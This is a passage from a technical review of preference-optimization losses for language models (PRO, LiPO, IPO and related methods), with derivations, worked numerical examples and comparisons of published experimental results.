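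Song and colleagues set the SFT weight $\lambda$ to $0.05(n-1)^2$, which is 0.05 for two responses, 0.2 for three and 0.8 for five. They also added a correction for near-ties, which they call a temperature. When a reward model has scored the responses, PRO multiplies each lower-ranked response's $p_i$ by its reward gap from $y_k$, and multiplies $p_k$ by the largest of these gaps. This weakens the penalty on responses that are almost as good as $y_k$.

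The team trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, first with the dataset's pairs of responses and then with lists of three, made by adding a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the lists and a different one scored the results, which removes one weakness of the RRHF experiments. The table gives average rewards from 0 to 100. The SFT row shows the model trained only to imitate the best response.

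| Method | Dataset pairs | With an Alpaca response | With a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO beat RRHF and SFT in all three settings, but this is weak evidence for learning from lists. With two responses, PRO's ranking term is an ordinary pairwise loss, so its 2.6-point lead over DPO in the first column can't come from using a list. In the second column, which used lists, DPO did slightly better than PRO. The ChatGPT lists were the only lists on which PRO had a clear lead.

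Longer lists also brought in better text to imitate. Adding one ChatGPT response raised plain SFT's score by 15 points and PRO's by 12.6. Results generally improved as the lists grew to five responses, but Alpaca responses after the first helped little, while additional ChatGPT responses kept helping. Variety also mattered. In lists of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. The SFT weight rose with list length, so these runs did not isolate the effect of length.

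Ranking the second response above the third added very little. When Song and colleagues kept only the first comparison, the best response against all the others, the reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 on the Alpaca lists and from 67.97 to 67.75 on the ChatGPT lists.

Human raters compared replies from PRO, trained on pairs, with the dataset's preferred replies. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged the same samples and gave PRO 55% wins and 41% losses.

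### What held PRO's text together

Song and colleagues also tested PRO without the SFT term, without the temperature, and without both. These tests bear on the dispute about SFT terms because PRO has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves. The table lists each reward followed by the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference reply.

| Training data | Full PRO | No SFT term | No temperature | Neither |
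|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset pairs | 55.35 / 21.5 | 53.25 / 9.9 | 55.04 / 21.4 | 46.17 / 5.1 |
| With Alpaca | 58.72 / 22.1 | 59.71 / 18.3 | 58.40 / 21.3 | 32.33 / 2.1 |
| With ChatGPT | 67.97 / 23.1 | 67.84 / 21.8 | 68.40 / 23.0 | 43.16 / 6.3 |

With neither, the model's BLEU score was very low. The ranking loss alone depends only on differences between the averages, so all the responses can lose probability together without increasing the loss. This allows likelihood displacement, which would explain the low score, although the team did not report the probabilities.

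More surprisingly, the temperature could nearly replace the SFT term on the lists of three. Song and colleagues suggest that it stops training from punishing good responses that rank lower. Another possible explanation is that, with three or more responses, the temperature also rewards the policy for keeping the whole list likely. It multiplies the best response's average log-probability by the largest factor, so if every average rises by the same amount, the best response's scaled score rises at least as much as any other and the loss falls. With two responses, both factors are equal and this effect disappears. This fits the results, in which removing the SFT term cut BLEU by more than half on pairs but only slightly on the ChatGPT lists.

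On the Alpaca lists, removing the SFT term raised the reward by one point but lowered BLEU by almost four. Anyone comparing the two versions by reward alone would have chosen the one without the term, even though its replies matched the reference replies less closely.

### LiPO: alignment as a ranking problem

Search engines have long used learning to rank, which trains a model to order documents by their relevance to a query. Liu and colleagues at Google treated the prompt as the query and the responses as the documents, so they could apply learning-to-rank losses to language models. Each response has a label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1 and a score $s_i$, which is its log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$, as in DPO.

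A ranking loss takes the labels and scores of one list and returns a number. At $\beta=0.1$, the scores of R1, R2 and R3 are 0.1, −0.05 and −0.1. The table, which numbers responses from best to worst, shows how existing alignment methods correspond to older ranking losses.

| Ranking loss | Alignment method | Loss on one list | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise hinge | SLiC | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\max(0,1-(s_i-s_j))$ | 2.60 |
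| Pairwise logistic | DPO | $\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)})$ | 1.89 |
| List-MLE | PRO, Plackett–Luce DPO | $-\sum_k\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j\ge k}e^{s_j}}$ | 1.65 |
| Softmax | NCE | $-\sum_k\frac{\psi_k}{\sum_j\psi_j}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$ | 1.05 |

MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation, and NCE is a noise-contrastive method that trains on explicit rewards. The paper omits the minus sign from the softmax loss. The values in the last column are on different scales, so a lower value does not mean a better fit. For list-MLE, the policy gives R1 a 37% chance of coming first and R2 a 51% chance of beating R3, so the loss is 0.99 + 0.67. Before training, when all the scores were zero, the loss was $\log 6\approx 1.79$.

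The SLiC and PRO losses in LiPO's experiments differ from the original methods. The SLiC loss is a later variant that uses log-ratios instead of log-probabilities and has no SFT term. The PRO loss also drops its SFT term, along with its temperature, and replaces length-adjusted probabilities with log-ratios. This makes it the Plackett–Luce version of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived but did not test. The LiPO experiments therefore compare ranking losses under the same implicit KL control. They do not test SLiC or PRO as originally proposed, or the value of SFT terms.

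### The lambda weight

Liu and colleagues had two complaints about the older methods. Pairwise losses ignore where a pair stands in the list, and both pairwise losses and list-MLE ignore the size of the label gaps. Their own method, LiPO-λ, addresses both by giving each pair a weight based on discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality:

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)},\qquad G_i=2^{\psi_i}-1,\qquad D(\tau)=\log(1+\tau)$$

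The gain $G_i$ grows with the label. The position $\tau_i$ is the response's rank under the policy's scores, with 1 at the top. The discount $D$ gives more weight to mistakes near the top than to mistakes lower down.

Suppose responses $i$ and $j$ swap places while everything else stays where it is. Only two terms of the sum change, and the size of the change is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\left|\frac{G_i}{D(\tau_i)}+\frac{G_j}{D(\tau_j)}-\frac{G_i}{D(\tau_j)}-\frac{G_j}{D(\tau_i)}\right|=|G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{D(\tau_j)}\right|$$

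This is the lambda weight. LiPO-λ multiplies each pair's logistic loss by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\big)$$

In the running example, the gains are 0.866, 0.516 and 0.072. The scores rank the responses correctly, so with natural logarithms the values of $1/D$ are 1.443, 0.910 and 0.721.

| Pair | Gain difference | Discount difference | Lambda weight |
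|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 0.350 | 0.532 | 0.187 |
| R1 and R3 | 0.794 | 0.721 | 0.573 |
| R2 and R3 | 0.444 | 0.189 | 0.084 |

The pair R1 and R3 has about two-thirds of the total weight. The labels of R2 and R3 differ more than those of R1 and R2, but the pair R2 and R3 has less than half as much weight as R1 and R2 because its responses rank in the last two places.

The gradients show which scores each loss affects most. The next table lists how strongly a training step pushes each score. Positive numbers mean the score rises, and negative numbers mean it falls.

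| Loss | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, all pairs | +0.91 | +0.02 | −0.94 |
| List-MLE | +0.63 | +0.17 | −0.79 |
| LiPO-λ | +0.34 | −0.05 | −0.30 |

List-MLE has its largest effect on the worst response, R3, which it lowers because R3 loses every comparison. It also raises the middle response, R2. LiPO-λ has its largest effect on the best response, R1, which it raises. It lowers R2 slightly, because keeping R1 above R2 affects DCG more than keeping R2 above R3.

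Liu and colleagues describe two lists, one with labels (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and the other with labels (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The total lambda weight is about 50 times as large for the first list. Pairs with nearly equal labels, where the ranking is most likely to be wrong, therefore have little influence. This slows overfitting to the labels of those pairs but doesn't prevent it, because the weight is still positive and the loss it multiplies is still DPO's.

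### LiPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues (2024) used models that were small even for that year. The policy was T5-large, with 770 million parameters. After fine-tuning it, they sampled eight responses per prompt and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to compare every pair. They labeled each response with its average probability of winning. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 and gave the pairwise losses every pair in the list, so that all the methods trained on the same responses.

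The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and responding to prompts from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data (HH). The table shows how often each model's output beat the dataset's own target text, with 95% intervals. The proxy judge is the reward model, and PaLM 2 is a separate large language model.

| Loss | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | HH, proxy | HH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
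| Squared error | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 39.9 ± 1.2 | 57.6 ± 1.2 | 22.0 ± 0.9 |
| Sigmoid | 64.1 ± 1.2 | 49.3 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 1.1 | 25.7 ± 0.9 |
| Softmax (NCE) | 75.4 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 1.1 | 28.9 ± 1.0 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 67.2 ± 1.2 | 89.7 ± 0.7 | 42.1 ± 1.0 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 67.1 ± 1.2 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 44.8 ± 1.0 |
| List-MLE | 88.3 ± 0.8 | 67.1 ± 1.1 | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 43.3 ± 1.0 |
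| LiPO-λ | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 92.6 ± 0.6 | 47.9 ± 1.0 |

List-MLE did not beat pairwise DPO on either task. Treating the ranking as a single event, the main theoretical attraction of PRO and Plackett–Luce DPO, brought no measurable benefit when DPO was trained on all the pairs.

LiPO-λ did best in every column, but its lead in the proxy columns means less than it appears to. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training responses, select a checkpoint from each run and score the results. That model's accuracy on held-out human preferences was 73% for summaries and 70% for dialogue, so a policy could raise its score considerably by learning the model's mistakes. For this reason, they also used PaLM 2 as a judge. In its ratings, LiPO-λ beat DPO by 3.1 points on dialogue, well outside the intervals, and by 1.2 points on summaries, where the intervals overlap.

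The two losses at the top of the table fit each score to its label separately. Both did poorly, and Liu and colleagues conclude that label values are not enough without comparisons. The squared-error loss has a more specific problem, because it trains each score $s_i$ to equal its label, and the labels average about 0.5. At $\beta=0.05$, the average target log-ratio is therefore 10, which would require the policy to make its own eight samples, good and bad, about 22,000 times as likely as they are under the reference model. The sigmoid loss, whose target for an average response is zero, did better. The failure of squared error here is therefore not evidence against bounded targets in general, such as IPO's target for the difference between two responses.

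On summaries, most of the losses, including DPO with all pairs, performed better when the list grew beyond two responses. LiPO-λ was the only one that improved steadily up to eight responses. Removing either the gains or the discounts from its weight made it worse on both tasks.

Human raters saw outputs from three of the methods side by side and chose the best. The numbers do not add up to 100% because some comparisons had no winner.

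| Method | TL;DR, T5-large | HH, T5-large | TL;DR, T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19% | 20% | 25% |
| List-MLE | 16% | 20% | 19% |
| LiPO-λ | 40% | 27% | 27% |

On summaries by the small model, people chose LiPO-λ twice as often as DPO. With T5-XXL, a policy of 11 billion parameters, the lead almost disappeared. On dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2, the lead also shrank, from 3.1 points to 1.0. The choice of loss may matter less for stronger models.

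The last experiment used OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses to each prompt. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the target text, DPO 25.5% and list-MLE 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO comes to two or three prompts. The data had ranks but no scores, so the labels were evenly spaced at 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. Any advantage here would have to come from weighting positions in the ranking, since these labels did not show whether a win was narrow or clear.

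### Whether the advantage has held

Later tests support training on more responses per prompt much more clearly than they support listwise losses. The best evidence comes from outside Google: *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) built lists of eight responses and trained Qwen2-0.5B and Mistral-7B with most of the losses above, using log-ratio scores throughout. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

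| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst only | 57.95 | 74.75 |
| DPO, best against each other response | 58.74 | 86.69 |
| DPO, all pairs | 57.23 | 82.79 |
| List-MLE | 57.05 | 83.46 |
| Lambda weights | 58.72 | 86.13 |
| OPO | 61.64 | 87.54 |

Training on several pairs instead of one raised Mistral-7B's win rate by 8 to 12 points. The methods that used the whole list differed much less from one another. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 85% is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so OPO's lead over lambda weights or over the simplest multi-pair DPO could be chance. Zhao and colleagues think a single pair does badly because the worst of eight responses is often too easy to reject. On the small model, extra pairs made no clear difference to the win rate.

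OPO, their own method, trains on a smooth approximation of NDCG, which is DCG divided by the highest value possible for the list. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) took a similar approach. The approximation has to be rough for this kind of loss to work. In the running example, the scores already rank the three responses correctly, so the exact NDCG is 1 and provides no gradient, even though the policy has barely moved from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues found that results got worse as the approximation got closer to the exact NDCG. LiPO-λ avoids this problem because it uses DCG only to weight a logistic loss, which still has a gradient when the order is correct.

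Haldar and colleagues compared pairwise and Plackett–Luce DPO on rankings of five responses, using the same number of training steps. The listwise version raised the correlation between the policy's probabilities and the target order from 0.100 to 0.113 on one model, from 0.042 to 0.047 on a second and from 0.448 to 0.453 on a third. These gains are consistent but tiny, and the correlation only measures how well a model orders existing responses, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better ones. Using equal steps may also favour the listwise loss, because it uses a whole ranking at once, while the pairwise loss splits the same ranking into ten separate comparisons.

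Their own method, f-RPO, did much better on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. One version beat its untrained base model 81% of the time on Qwen 1.5B and 55% on Llama 8B, compared with 57% and 49% for Plackett–Luce DPO. Lists alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since both methods trained on them. This version of f-RPO passes each response's score through the sigmoid function and adds the results, weighted by rank. For three responses the weights would be +0.67, +0.11 and −0.78, close to the forces that list-MLE exerts in the running example. The main difference is that the sigmoid levels off, so pushing an already extreme score further barely improves the objective.

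Tang and Feng derived a similar loss from the Mallows model, in which rankings become less probable the further they are from a central one. Their pairwise loss is proportional to $\sigma(s_l-s_w)$, the probability of the wrong result under Bradley–Terry. It omits DPO's logarithm and is therefore bounded, which limits the damage from a mislabelled pair. They report gains over other methods on three models of seven to nine billion parameters. In the tests by Haldar and colleagues, Tang and Feng's method beat Plackett–Luce DPO on all four models. It also works when people name only the best response or the top few.

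There is little evidence on tied and noisy rankings. Haldar and colleagues kept only lists whose neighbouring scores were well separated, so their results apply to clean data. In their survey of earlier work, they list ties, inconsistent AI judges and circular preferences as open difficulties. Label values should help with ties, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to collect them. It proves that no method can always find the most preferred model from order alone, because order does not show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another. LiPO's labels only partly meet this need. They measure how surely one response beats the others, so a small improvement that every judge notices would look like a large one.

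People may also rank the same responses differently depending on what they care about. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) combines several such rankings with adjustable weights. It reports gains over DPO, but mainly on accuracy benchmarks, which are weak evidence of whether people prefer the answers.

All of these methods learn from fixed lists. f-GRPO, an online relative of f-RPO, instead samples a group of responses from the current policy. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With the labels 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 as rewards, the results are +1.11, +0.20 and −1.31, so training would slightly raise the probability of R2, the response labelled 0.6. If R2 had been grouped with responses labelled 0.9 and 0.8, its reward would have been below average, and training would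 have lowered its probability.

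## IPO: a bounded target for every preference

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a finite target for the log-ratio margin on each pair, however one-sided the labels are. Azar and colleagues designed it to prevent label overfitting, where DPO keeps widening the margin on a pair because all its recorded judgements agree. IPO uses the same log-ratios as DPO and has no SFT term, so it relies entirely on implicit KL control.

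### One objective for RLHF, DPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues start from preferences instead of rewards. Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $\mu$ be the data policy, the source of the responses that people compared. This is often the reference model itself. The aim is a policy that does well against $\mu$ without moving far from the reference model:

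$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The function $\Psi$ (psi) turns a probability of winning into a payoff, and can be any non-decreasing function. The number $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The formulas omit the prompt for brevity.

The best policy has the same form as in RLHF, with the average payoff $g(y)$ in place of the reward:

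$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{g(y)/\tau},\qquad g(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y')\big)\big]$$

To recover RLHF, let $\Psi$ be the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under Bradley–Terry, $p(y\succ y')=\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, and the log-odds of $\sigma(z)$ is simply $z$. The average payoff is then

$$g(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[r(y')]$$

The last term is the same for every $y$, so it does not affect which policy is best. The rest is RLHF's objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

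RLHF and DPO in effect score a response by its log-odds of being preferred. Raising its chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.3%, though most developers would probably care more about the first improvement.

### How certain preferences cancel the KL penalty

Log-odds have no upper limit. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, the reward is infinite, and it stays infinite after division by any $\tau$. The KL penalty cannot offset this. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, moving all of it to $y$ adds only $\tau\log 2$ to the penalty. The best policy therefore gives $y'$ zero probability even when $\tau$ is very large.

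Truly unanimous preferences are rare, but small samples often look unanimous. In the earlier example of an 80% preference, three judgements all favour the better response 51% of the time, and ten do so 11% of the time. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that when each prompt has one pair and one label, as in some public datasets, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the reference model.

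That result describes the end point of training, which real runs never reach. At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 50, DPO's gradient is about 1% of its initial size. Hu and colleagues credit limits such as early stopping and weight decay for keeping DPO models similar to their reference models. But the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes that training is free to reach it, which these limits can prevent. In a small simulation, the team added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives, and the two solutions moved further apart as the penalty grew.

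RLHF uses the same labels, so it could in principle have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that the reward model protects it. Fitting a unanimous pair perfectly would require an infinite reward gap, but developers regularise reward models, which keeps the gaps finite. If the reward model gives a unanimous pair a gap of 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference, RLHF's best margin is 30 at $\tau=0.1$ and 3 at $\tau=1$, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model. The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not test it.

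### From win rates to a squared loss

IPO replaces the log-odds with the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$. The payoff of a response is then its win rate against the data policy, written $p(y\succ\mu)$. For any two responses, dividing one optimal probability by the other and taking the log gives their best margin:

$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the margin can never exceed $1/\tau$. This derivation doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model and works even when preferences are circular.

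To train a policy towards these margins, one could minimise the squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The difficulty is that nobody knows the win rates. Azar and colleagues replace their difference with a single label $I$, which is 1 if the person preferred $y$ and 0 if the person preferred $y'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\left[\left(h(y,y')-\frac{I}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

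For any one pair this is a different target, but over the whole distribution the two losses differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares shows why. Both contain the same $h^2$, and the terms without $h$ do not depend on the policy, so only the products with $h$ matter. Write $u(y)$ for the log-ratio of $y$, so that $h=u(y)-u(y')$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[h\,I]=\mathbb{E}\big[h\,\big(p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\big(2p(y\succ\mu)-1\big)\,u(y)\big]$$

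This works because both responses come from the same distribution, which makes their average win rate exactly one half.

Each recorded pair can be read in two directions. The winner against the loser has label 1, and the loser against the winner has label 0. With $h$ as the winner's margin over the loser, averaging the two gives

$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\tau\right)^2+h^2\right]=\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

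The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Below the target, training widens the margin. Above it, training narrows the margin again, which DPO never does on a unanimous pair.

### Two responses

Suppose there are only two responses, everyone prefers the first, and the reference model and data policy both give each response a probability of one half. Against a response drawn from the data policy, the first response ties half the time and wins half the time. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 3/4, and the second response's is 1/4. The best margin is $0.5/\tau$, and the best policy gives the first response probability $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$.

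The table compares this with a true preference of 80%. It shows the probability of the better response under each method's optimum.

| $\tau$ or $\beta$ | DPO, 80% preference | DPO, unanimous | IPO, 80% preference | IPO, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.535 | 1 | 0.507 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.622 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 |

If the true preference is 80% but all the recorded labels happen to agree, DPO moves from the second column to the third. At a setting of 10, this raises the better response's probability from 0.535 to 1 under DPO, but only from 0.507 to 0.512 under IPO. At 0.1, DPO gives the better response almost all the probability even when the data are accurate, so the chance agreement makes little practical difference. IPO's advantage is clearest when developers want strong KL control.

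### The running example

At $\tau=0.1$, the IPO target is 5 for every pair. The table also shows RLHF's target margins when the labels are used as rewards, and the margins that minimise the three IPO losses together.

| Pair | Current margin | IPO loss | Margin from rewards | Best joint margin under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 over R2 | 1.5 | 12.25 | 3 | 3.33 |
| R1 over R3 | 2.0 | 9.00 | 8 | 6.67 |
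| R2 over R3 | 0.5 | 20.25 | 5 | 3.33 |

The policy can't reach all three targets, because if R1 led R2 by 5 and R2 led R3 by 5, R1 would lead R3 by 10 rather than 5. The best compromise is a gap of 3.33 between neighbouring responses and 6.67 between R1 and R3. The win-rate formula gives the same gaps. Against all three responses, counting itself as a tie, R1 has a win rate of 5/6, R2 of 1/2 and R3 of 1/6. Neighbouring win rates differ by 1/3, and dividing that by 0.1 gives 3.33.

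IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, because its loss depends only on the margin. In the earlier displacement example, the IPO loss on R1 and R2 would have been 4, lower than the 12.25 above, even though R1 lost most of its probability.

### When the solution is unique

Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has only one local minimum, the optimal policy for their objective. In the proof, each response has its own adjustable score, or logit, and the loss is a quadratic function of these logits. The loss is constant only along the direction that adds the same amount to every logit, which does not change any probability.

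The theorem assumes that the data policy and the reference model can produce exactly the same responses, and that the policy being trained can produce only those. The paper gives a counterexample with three responses, only two of which the data policy produces. The loss then determines the ratio between the probabilities of those two but doesn't constrain the probability of the third. At $\tau=1$ with a unanimous preference, the probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.0062, 0.0038, 0.99) both have the lowest possible loss. Preference datasets contain a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can write, so responses absent from the data are a problem for IPO as well as DPO.

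The theorem also doesn't apply to the weights of a language model. Changing one weight affects many responses at once, and the loss is no longer quadratic in the weights.

### The bandit experiments

In the original paper, Azar and colleagues experimented on bandit problems, in which a policy chooses from a few fixed options, and did not use a language model. In the main tests, the policy was three numbers converted to probabilities. They trained it for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting ten times.

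In one test with three options, each pair was compared once. The first option beat the other two, and the second beat the third. DPO gave the first option all the probability at every value of $\tau$, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when $\tau$ was large. Minimizing the IPO loss gives the three options probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at $\tau=1$, and of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.001 at $\tau=0.1$.

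In another test, one option never won a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero whatever the value of $\tau$, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on $\tau$. The authors consider this case more common in practice, since a small dataset will contain many responses with no recorded win. However, the dataset printed for this test has no comparisons involving that option. Neither loss would change the option's logit with that data, so the actual run presumably included a comparison that it lost.

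The last test used four options. The fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time, and the other three formed a cycle in which the first beat the second 99% of the time. The paper reports that at $\tau=0.1$ IPO chose the fourth option, while DPO chose the first because of its 99% win. The printed probabilities do not explain DPO's choice. If all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate, which is 69% for the fourth and 50% for the first. DPO's optimum should therefore also favour the fourth option, so some other detail of the set-up must have caused the difference.

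The first test is enough to confirm the mechanism, which already follows from the algebra. None of these tests measures how much label overfitting harms a language model that trains for only a few passes and learns from many prompts at once.

### One target for easy and hard pairs

IPO's loss sets the same target whether a preference is slight or obvious. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, argues that this makes IPO too cautious on some pairs. The target is a reward gap of $\tau h=0.5$, which corresponds to a 62% preference under Bradley–Terry. IPO therefore exaggerates the gap for pairs whose true gap is below 0.5 and understates it for pairs whose true gap is larger.

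In the running example, the reward gaps are 0.3 for R1 over R2, 0.8 for R1 over R3 and 0.5 for R2 over R3. IPO's target of 5 is too large for the first pair, too small for the second and correct for the third. But training on all three pairs together produces margins of 3.33, 6.67 and 3.33, which are closer overall to the reward-based margins of 3, 8 and 5 than a margin of 5 for every pair would be. Repeated labels also help. If people prefer a response 80% of the time and the labels reflect this, the best margin falls from 5 to 3. The objection is therefore strongest for datasets with one pair and one label per prompt, which are common.

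Rho's alternative, MADPO, first trains a reward model to estimate the gap for each pair. It then multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that strengthens training on pairs with small gaps and weakens it on pairs with large ones. This weighted loss still has no finite optimum for a pair with only one label, so MADPO slows label overfitting but, unlike IPO, does not impose a limit.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. A language model judged each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The table gives MADPO's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, across a range of sampling temperatures.

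| Opponent | MADPO's net win rate |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
| $\beta$-DPO | +2.2 to +11.3 |

$\beta$-DPO adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs. IPO's result is very poor, perhaps partly because it uses the same target for every pair. In a related stress test, MADPO treated reward gaps below 7 as small, so it would enlarge a gap of 3, which IPO's target shrinks to 0.5. Strengthening training on small gaps helped more on this task than weakening it on large ones. A version of MADPO that did only the first beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52 for a version that did only the second.

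The comparison covers only one task and one model. Rho chose $\beta$ for every method from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and a range that suits DPO may not suit IPO. MADPO also uses a separate reward model, which DPO and IPO were designed to avoid, although Azar and colleagues suggest that reward models provide useful regularisation.

### Prompts the model already handles well

*New Desiderata* raises a different objection. It proves that if a loss depends only on the margin and uses one setting for all prompts, it cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Both DPO and IPO are losses of this kind.

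Suppose people prefer one response to another 80% of the time, and the reference model already produces them in the ratio 4 to 1. With accurate labels, IPO at $\tau=0.1$ adds a margin of 3 and changes the ratio to about 80 to 1. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ adds a margin of 13.9 and changes it to about four million to one. Both losses measure change from the reference model, so keeping the ratio at 4 to 1 minimizes neither, even though that ratio already matches people's preferences.

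Whether this counts as damage depends on what the developer wants. Hu and colleagues assume that the ideal policy keeps some variety and reproduces people's preferences in proportion. A developer who wants the best answer every time would welcome the 80-to-1 ratio. RLHF's objective also always shifts probability towards higher rewards.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, extends the argument and also supports IPO's main claim. As $\tau$ grows, IPO's optimum approaches the reference model even when every pair has a single label, while DPO's does not. As $\tau$ approaches zero, both methods put all the probability on one response. In a test with three options whose ideal probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO and IPO both converged on the first option alone when $\tau$ was close to zero.

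Their own method, EXPO, has two versions. One, like IPO, uses a squared loss, but its target depends on the reference model:

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)}-\big[\lambda\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\lambda)\big]\right)^2,\qquad p_{\mathrm{ref}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

In the 4-to-1 example, accurate labels make the average target 80%, so the loss does not push the policy to change. In the running example with $\lambda=0.5$, the target is 0.56 for R1 over R2, a pair the reference model ranks in the wrong order, and 0.99 for R1 over R3, a pair it ranks correctly. IPO therefore gives pairs different targets without using a reward model.

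The other version bears directly on the dispute between SFT terms and KL penalties. It combines a preference loss with an imitation term on responses written by the reference model. Minimising that term is the same as minimising a KL divergence with the two models in the opposite order from RLHF:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi(y)]+\text{constant}$$

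An SFT term is thus a form of KL penalty when it trains on the reference model's own responses, but not when it trains on preferred responses, because those have been selected.

### Summing or averaging log-probabilities

The IPO loss can be reimplemented in a few lines, but values of $\tau$ are comparable only between implementations that follow the same conventions. The most important convention is whether the code sums or averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens. The derivation requires the sum, because the objective concerns the probability of a whole response.

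If both responses have $n$ tokens, averaging divides the margin by $n$ but leaves the target at $1/(2\tau)$. The total margin must then reach $n/(2\tau)$, which has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by $n$. At $\tau=0.1$, the ten-token responses in the running example would need a total margin of 50 instead of 5, and 200-token responses would need 1,000.

Such targets can force the policy to make the rejected response much less likely. R1 has an average log-probability of −2 under the reference model, and it can't rise above zero, so R1 can contribute at most 2 to the margin. To reach an average margin of 5 over R2, the policy would have to lower R2's average from −1.8 to −4.8 or below.

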